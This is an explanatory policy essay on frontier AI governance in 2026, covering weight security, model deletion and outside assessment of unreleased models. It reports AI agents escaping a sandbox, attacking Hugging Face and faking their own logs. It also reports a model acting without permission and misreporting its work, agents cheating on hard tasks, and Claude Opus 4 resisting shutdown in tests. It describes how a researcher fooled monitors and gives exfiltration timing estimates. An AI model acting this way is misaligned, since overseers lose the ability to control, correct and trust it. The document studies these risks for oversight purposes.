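Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, show how large the differences can be. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets the companies' losses beside their models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Company's own loss figure | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
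| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have similar scores on the index, but one company's loss figure is more than three times the other's. Even the index slightly favours Anthropic, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-up.

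The table also shows that Anthropic's internal November model leads its public Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. In the summer, the internal Model 2 led the public Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, on what appears to be the same index. The gap therefore seems to have widened during the autumn, as the insiders who spoke to Axios suggested. Outsiders can confirm such figures only with the company's help. METR had that help when Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

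### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic published the figures in its chief science officer's reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a capability limit on it.

His first objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had listed the same weakness. The relationship between loss and capability may also change over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that progress on the capability index had not sped up as much as improvement in OpenAI's loss. Pachocki offers a reason for caution about that comparison. No model can predict text perfectly, and as models approach the unknown limit, smaller improvements in loss may bring larger gains in intelligence.

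Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A company facing a limit could change the last phase of pre-training to make the loss look worse, then recover the ability through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. It could lower its score on the capability index only by making a worse product or lying about the results. This objection is strong against a legal limit but weaker against a simple record, because a developer has less reason to distort a number that triggers no duties.

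The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pre-trained model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, which could partly explain its low score.

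Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models can improve at the same pace. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

OpenAI and Kaplan disagree less about measurement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" to set capability limits. Kaplan would combine perplexity with the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI contributes to research. He also notes that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so training compute alone would be a poor substitute for any of these measures.

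The perplexity figure would fit best in a register's entry for each pre-training run, with separate test results for every version made from that run. Inspectors can check the figure easily because it stays the same indefinitely for a given file and text. For the same reason, it can't show what the stored model could do with a better harness or another round of training.

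## Who should have access to the weights, and when should they be deleted?

A company can grant permission to run an unreleased model separately from permission to copy its weights. People who can run the model send it requests and read its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. People who can copy the weights can run the model anywhere, where the company can't monitor them. The company can revoke access to the model on its servers within minutes, but it can't take back weights that someone has already copied.

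OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has separate rules for access to an unreleased model's weights and for use of the model through its interface. OpenAI encrypts the weights, requires several people to approve access to them and keeps detailed logs. Only authorised staff can use the model through its interface, and OpenAI limits how many requests they can send.

Very few people need to copy the weights. Programmers and testers only need to run the model. Researchers who study its internal signals need deeper access, but they can work on the company's machines. Engineers who move the weights between servers can use a tool that sends them only to approved servers. Nobody needs day-to-day access to an idle model.

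People who can only run a model can still distil a smaller one from its answers, so a cap on requests is useful too. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could get a well-behaved model to send its weights to a foreign government. To prevent this, a company has to make sure that no agent's tools can reach the weights, whoever is instructing the agent.

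### Protecting the file

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the cheapest way to protect them. A company needs at least two, in different buildings, in case a drive fails, but every extra copy has to be guarded. Each server running a model also holds a copy of its weights in memory, so shutting the model down removes many copies at once.

The company can also require more than one person to approve each use of the file. In its May 2025 account of its "ASL-3" security measures, Anthropic describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for access that expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't get the weights without deceiving or recruiting a colleague.

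Staff tiers limit who can request access to the weights. In the sample register, 14 people can copy Alder-2, the internal-use model. Most of them probably need to do so only occasionally, so the company could give them permission for a few hours at a time. The most senior staff need limits too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should restrict what even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers can do with internal models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own.

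Logs show who opened the file and when, but only if the people and agents they record can't edit them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident faked entries in some of their own records. A company should therefore send its logs to a separate system that a different team controls. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work in one place and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

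Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. It protects an idle model better than a running one, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights before using them. A company can also divide the key among several people. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets a different point on the curve. If the curve is a quadratic, any three points determine it, but two give no information about the key. A company could give one point to each of five people, and any three of them could then unlock the model.

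### How long a theft takes

A large model's size gives its owner some protection, because a thief has to move a lot of data to steal it over a network. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

Anthropic has started to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. It hopes to make the limits low enough that it would probably detect a thief before the transfer finished, even if the thief had already broken into many of its systems. Stealing the weights over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take a hundred times as long as over one running at 1 gigabit per second.

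| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-2, 2 terabytes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Alder-2, compressed to a quarter of its size | 1 hour 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Alder-3, 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

The limit protects small models much less. A thief could steal Alder-3, which the company distilled from Alder-2, in less than a day even over the slow line. A thief could also compress a large model before sending it, at some loss of quality. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the company also has to control who can connect one.

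A company that serves a model to millions of customers can't set a very low limit on outbound data, because it has to send them the model's answers. An idle model produces no answers, so its limit can be much lower. Anthropic says it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. A company could do this today for an idle model with little disruption.

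### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop in most cases.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
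| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The table still lists the right attackers to consider, but AI has made the resources it lists for them out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network at a median cost of $168. A real attack would cost more, but a small group with a capable model can now attempt attacks that RAND expected to require a large team.

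Developers say little about which RAND security level they have reached. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures are more than 100 new controls meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They are close to SL3, but they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, employees working for a foreign state, or direct attacks by states. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to keep or improve these protections. It says the industry would probably need about SL4 for models that could replace leading weapons scientists or automate AI research, but it does not commit to reaching that level by itself. In its governance framework, OpenAI lists its security measures and certifications but does not claim a RAND level.

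RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic (2026) cited this judgment when it rewrote its policy in February.

Anthropic explains in its policy's change log that it excluded sophisticated insiders because the weapons risk it had in mind requires many people to have unguarded access. It thought a trick that defeats a public model's safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access. This argument works for a model on sale but is weak for an unreleased one, which the public can't trick. It is weaker still if the unreleased model can break into networks, because a single thief could do great damage with it.

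### Leaks on record

The best-documented leaks of weights involve older or smaller models, and in two of the clearest cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In another case, hackers broke into the start-up NovelAI in 2022, and its image-generating models soon circulated online.

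These cases became public because the people who had the files shared them. A government that stole a model would keep quiet, and the developer would still have its own copy, so the lack of a known theft from a leading developer is only weak evidence that none has happened.

The leaks also show why limited release should only give people permission to run a model. Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights and could not recall them after the leak, whereas the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview never held its weights.

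### When developers' own rules begin

Most leading developers have promised to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) found such measures in 11 of 12 companies' policies. The exception was Naver, a South Korean company. Eight of the 12 policies also set conditions for halting development. The policies differ on when the weight protections start.

| Policy | Security of the weights | Other safeguards before release |
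|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | During development, once a model reaches "High" capability | During development at "Critical"; for hacking ability, before large-scale internal use at "High" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better | A published risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Rises with capability, from about SL2 to SL4 | A safety review before large-scale internal use of models that greatly speed up AI research |

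OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most specific about timing. A model at the High level can, for example, give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must protect such a model's weights during development but can wait until release to add safeguards against misuse. Only a model at the Critical level also requires safeguards throughout development against misuse and its own harmful actions, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

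The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap between the two levels. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating for hacking ability, and the prototype behind most of the attack was similar in scale. If the prototype was also at the High level, the framework required OpenAI to secure the prototype's weights but did not clearly require safeguards against its behaviour during a test.

OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out this level for Astra, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It had strengthened its safeguards before updating the document that was supposed to set the standard in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, also criticizes the appendix on security for High models for consisting mostly of principles.

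Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0, uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Outsiders can check a specific level more easily than a promise of "appropriate" security, but recommending a level doesn't show that the company has met it.

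The policies mostly tie new checks to capability, release or use. A developer that stores a finished model without testing it might never learn that the model had crossed a threshold. It would be safer to tightly secure the weights of every large model from the end of training and relax that security only after tests show that the model is less dangerous.

### OpenAI's safeguards for its strongest models

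In August 2026 OpenAI went well beyond its framework. It put stronger barriers around any program that runs model-written code and redesigned its networks so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to reach the internet. It also removed shared services that agents might exploit, like the one they had turned into a message board, and cut back the permanent permissions held by staff and software.

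In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors read the model's internal signals at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes before they should pause the work.

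Monitoring a job increases the computing it needs by about 20 percent, so a job that used 10,000 chips would need roughly 2,000 more. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use.

If both half-hours run out, a thief with a 1-gigabit line could take 450 gigabytes before anyone acted. That is less than a quarter of a 2-terabyte model but more than four times the size of Alder-3. Responding within an hour might therefore prevent the theft of a large model, but it would be too slow to protect a small one unless the company also limited outgoing data.

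The alerts seem to work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the system after studying that incident, so the replay was an easy test. Better evidence comes from the real escape on 20 September, when the system promptly raised an alert and a person began to review it three minutes later.

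Staff took much longer to stop the run. OpenAI has since described a central control that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control removes the technical delay, but someone still has to give the order.

By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also rules out live internet access while frontier models are in training. But once staff use a model for everyday work, they can connect it to the internet and to the company's chat and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

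Most of these measures have no effect on an idle model because it has no activity to monitor. The exceptions are the stronger encryption and weight protection that OpenAI announced for Astra on 7 August.

### The case for deleting a model

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a company might consider deleting a model's weights. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but held it back because it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the older model has little obvious commercial use, but its weights would still be valuable to a thief.

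Deleting every copy would end the risk of theft and insider misuse. It would also prevent anyone from making the model more dangerous later with better tools or further training. And it would remove the temptation to release the model after all if the company came under financial pressure.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, recommends that a developer stop training a model that reaches the Critical level, preferably return to an earlier checkpoint and, if necessary, delete the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately, even with temporary measures. The 2026 policy does not include this requirement.

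Deleting a model protects most against theft while the model is well ahead of anything a thief could get elsewhere. Once rivals have released something equally capable, a thief gains little by stealing the older model. But the developer also has the most use for a model while it is well ahead, so it is likely to delete the model only after deletion has little benefit, unless a rule makes it act sooner.

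### The case for keeping it

Investigators can't run a deleted model to help explain an accident. OpenAI has locked away the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, but investigators could still run it later. They could test whether it attacks again when its tasks are solvable, or whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. If OpenAI had deleted the prototype in July, investigators would have only the records, some of which the agents had altered.

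Old models are also useful for research. OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its successor to study which changes in training reduced the unwanted behaviour. If it deleted the weights and later needed them, it would have to repeat at least part of the training, and small differences between machines would prevent it from getting exactly the same model back.

Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have interests that matter morally, but if they do, deleting a model might harm it. This is one reason the company promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of released models and of those in significant internal use. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about their successors.

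Anthropic's promise not to delete retired models also has a safety purpose. In fictional test scenarios, when Claude Opus 4 had no acceptable way to object to being shut down and replaced, it sometimes behaved badly to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to resist retirement if they won't be deleted. This is plausible, but a model would have to know about the promise and believe it. Even then, a model trained to pursue some goal might resist because it can't pursue that goal while in storage.

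The welfare argument supports keeping one copy of a model. It doesn't require keeping many copies or letting many people use them, so it conflicts with security less than it seems to. Anthropic's promise to keep models doesn't cover failed runs or prototypes that staff barely used, so the company can still delete them.

### Locking a model away

The best choice for most dangerous models is to keep two encrypted copies offline, divide the key among several people and delete every other copy. Investigators could still reopen the model, but a thief would need both an encrypted copy and enough pieces of the key. A company should store a model involved in a serious incident this way at least until outside investigations are over.

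Helpful-only versions, which lack refusal training, need less debate. A developer loses little by deleting one when tests end, because it can usually recreate the version from the original model at low cost. Deletion also adds little security if the developer keeps the original, because a thief who stole the original could remove its refusal training.

Deleting the weights makes sense when a company can't protect even an offline copy from the people likely to want it, or when the company is closing down and nobody trustworthy will take them. Companies need a rule for both cases in advance, because by then they may have few security staff left and creditors who regard the weights as an asset.

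### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have already made companies delete models, though for misusing personal data and not because the models were dangerous. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to build face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures. The FTC reached similar settlements with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

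These cases show that an American agency can get a model destroyed as a legal remedy. They don't establish a power to destroy a lawfully trained model because of what it can do, and such a power would probably need a new law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows exceptions to the promise to preserve models in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement.

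The FTC relied largely on the companies' word. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement, under penalty of perjury.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy survives

An inspector can check a file's hash against the register, watch staff erase the drive and confirm that this copy is gone. But copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so these checks can't show whether another copy exists, which could be on a drive in another country.

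Even an honest developer may not be sure it has deleted every copy of the weights. Backup systems copy files automatically, servers keep temporary copies, and an employee may have saved a checkpoint years earlier under another name. Even in an emergency, OpenAI at first overlooked a checkpoint related to its July prototype. A thief might also have a copy without the developer knowing.

If a company has only ever stored a model in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every stored copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. But inspectors then have to establish that nobody kept a copy of the key, which is far smaller than the model and even easier to hide. They also have to trust that nobody saved a decrypted copy of the model while it was running.

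The model's abilities can also survive in its descendants, as Alder-1's did in Alder-2 and Alder-3. An order to destroy a model would have to name those descendants too, and officials would know about them only if the company had declared them.

When a developer says it has deleted a model's weights, a register should list the model as "declared deleted", with the date and the name of the executive who signed the declaration. If an unaltered copy turned up later, officials would know whose declaration to question. The law could make a false declaration a crime and reward employees who expose one.

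## What can outside assessors see today?

In 2026 the largest American developers began to let outside researchers examine unreleased models, sometimes on company premises. Most of these researchers come from non-profits. Their agreements with the companies determine which models they see, which staff they may talk to and how much the public learns afterwards. Nearly all of this work concerns models in training or internal use, so it reveals little about models in storage.

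### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest study so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it in May.

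Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also gave METR private information to cover what it could not observe, including the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a public report after the companies had approved the confidential details it could disclose.

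METR assessed whole companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a model launch. This suits unreleased models because each assessment can include whatever models the company is running at the time.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as they could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, a METR researcher wrote 16 plans that would get past Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling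 the two sets apart, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

METR found that agents cheat when a task is too hard for them, and that extra computing power can help them finish it or appear to. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task after METR made it difficult enough. Those conditions were extreme, and 80,000 Hours points out that companies report much lower rates in their own documents. METR had documented 44 incidents but knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

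The most direct evidence about opportunity came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort and suspected that 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained. Anthropic was fixing problems as he found them. But Rein had an advantage over a real model because he could plan in private. The most capable models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had read his notes. He expected that if a model attempted anything substantial, the monitors would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

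Model weights were somewhat better protected than computing power, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already required a second person to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's finding that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

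The attack on Hugging Face in July soon supported that forecast. OpenAI's staff stopped the agents once they understood the attack, which fits METR's view that agents could not withstand an active investigation. But the attack also shows a limit of that finding, because OpenAI took a long time to realise there was something to investigate. METR had already found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality.

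### What the companies could withhold

None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit a report for approval, so METR was more independent this time.

Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without mention.

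METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell which of the four had the weakest monitoring, and that company feels little public pressure to improve.

The most important limit on this evidence is that a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without readers ever learning that it had taken part. The four companies that stayed may have had the least to hide, so readers can't assume that other developers are equally safe.

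The alarming part of the conclusion, that small rogue deployments were plausible, is hard to attribute to these terms, because the companies had every reason to remove evidence for it and METR still reached it. The reassuring part is somewhat more open to doubt. It rests largely on weaknesses that METR observed for itself, but the published terms gave METR no evident way to check that a company had handed over its strongest model. A developer could have kept back a better one, or finished training one the week after the assessment ended.

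### The later study of Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report on all four companies had appeared by early December. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one later exercise, from August to October 2026. Those dates match those of a study of Anthropic alone.

In that study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. Since the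 company's measured rate of progress had only about doubled, they were probably overestimating, or much of the extra work did little to improve the models.

METR also learned of models that outsiders knew little or nothing about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, which finished in August or September, and Model 4, which finished in September or October. It also mentions an unreleased model from 2022. This list is the closest thing to a public inventory of a frontier developer's stockpile. But METR was studying research speed and had no reason to list every model. The article doesn't show whether Anthropic still runs the 2022 model or how many others it has.

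METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and that the public version understated the acceleration overall, which nobody could have established from the public version alone.

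However, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it, and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

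This is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide measurements of how large the speedup is. The redactions also limited METR's ability to publish its more detailed estimates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a trusted assessor's verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence.

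### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a separate and more permanent arrangement that gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the company and evaluators understand about its systems. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

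Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators, who may also work with its competitors, could leak architectural details, though it will try to share them when an assessment requires it. METR separates the team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

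METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. These terms are much stronger than those of the spring pilot.

Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only organization in the top tier.

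Anthropic still chooses its assessors. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open. Public attention presumably helped, since both companies had promised embedded evaluators in September.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. The researchers saw code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could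 not disclose whether OpenAI had redacted the summary.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It is checking whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
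- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints and monitoring records from that run.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is spending six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so this is closer to consulting than to outside assessment.

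All of this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

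Apollo also can't publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Companies reasonably don't want gossip published as fact. But employees are probably the best source on an undeclared model, and a worried engineer is unlikely to come forward if the assessor then has to tell the company.

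Transluce will see at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it has agreed not to publish any results about such models. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will read them. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

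Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final word on much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four projects but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers who think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

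OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI had kept tight control of METR's Hugging Face investigation. The new terms improve on that arrangement, though they are weaker than Anthropic's.

### Government institutes

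Government testers also depend on developers' permission. The UK's AI Security Institute obtains frontier models under voluntary agreements with the leading laboratories, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a similar agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two new security flaws in it.

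The institutes have expertise in weapons and national security that a non-profit would struggle to match. But they mostly see models that companies plan to release, as the UK institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra. When a company doesn't plan to release a research model, neither the company nor an institute has an obvious occasion to arrange a test.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Unreleased models covered | Who may publish | Who may redact |
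|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | Each company's most capable internal models | METR, without company approval | Each company, for its own information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer | None in particular; they studied the monitoring system | Both, but only a broad summary | OpenAI, and the assessors could not disclose it |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Data on several, including Models 2, 3 and 4 | METR | Anthropic, for any non-public information |
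| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except architecture | METR, without company approval | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints | Apollo | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI, autumn | Checkpoints from one large training run | METR | OpenAI, for confidential information |
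| Transluce at OpenAI | At least one internal-only model | Transluce, but only about released models | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models in training | Goodfire | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| UK and US government institutes | Models that a developer agrees to share, usually before release | The institutes | Depends on each voluntary agreement |

No arrangement in the table expressly entitles an assessor to a full list of a company's stored models. METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of compiling one, since it can ask almost any employee.

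### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) have promised the US government that they will accept some outside checks. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people.

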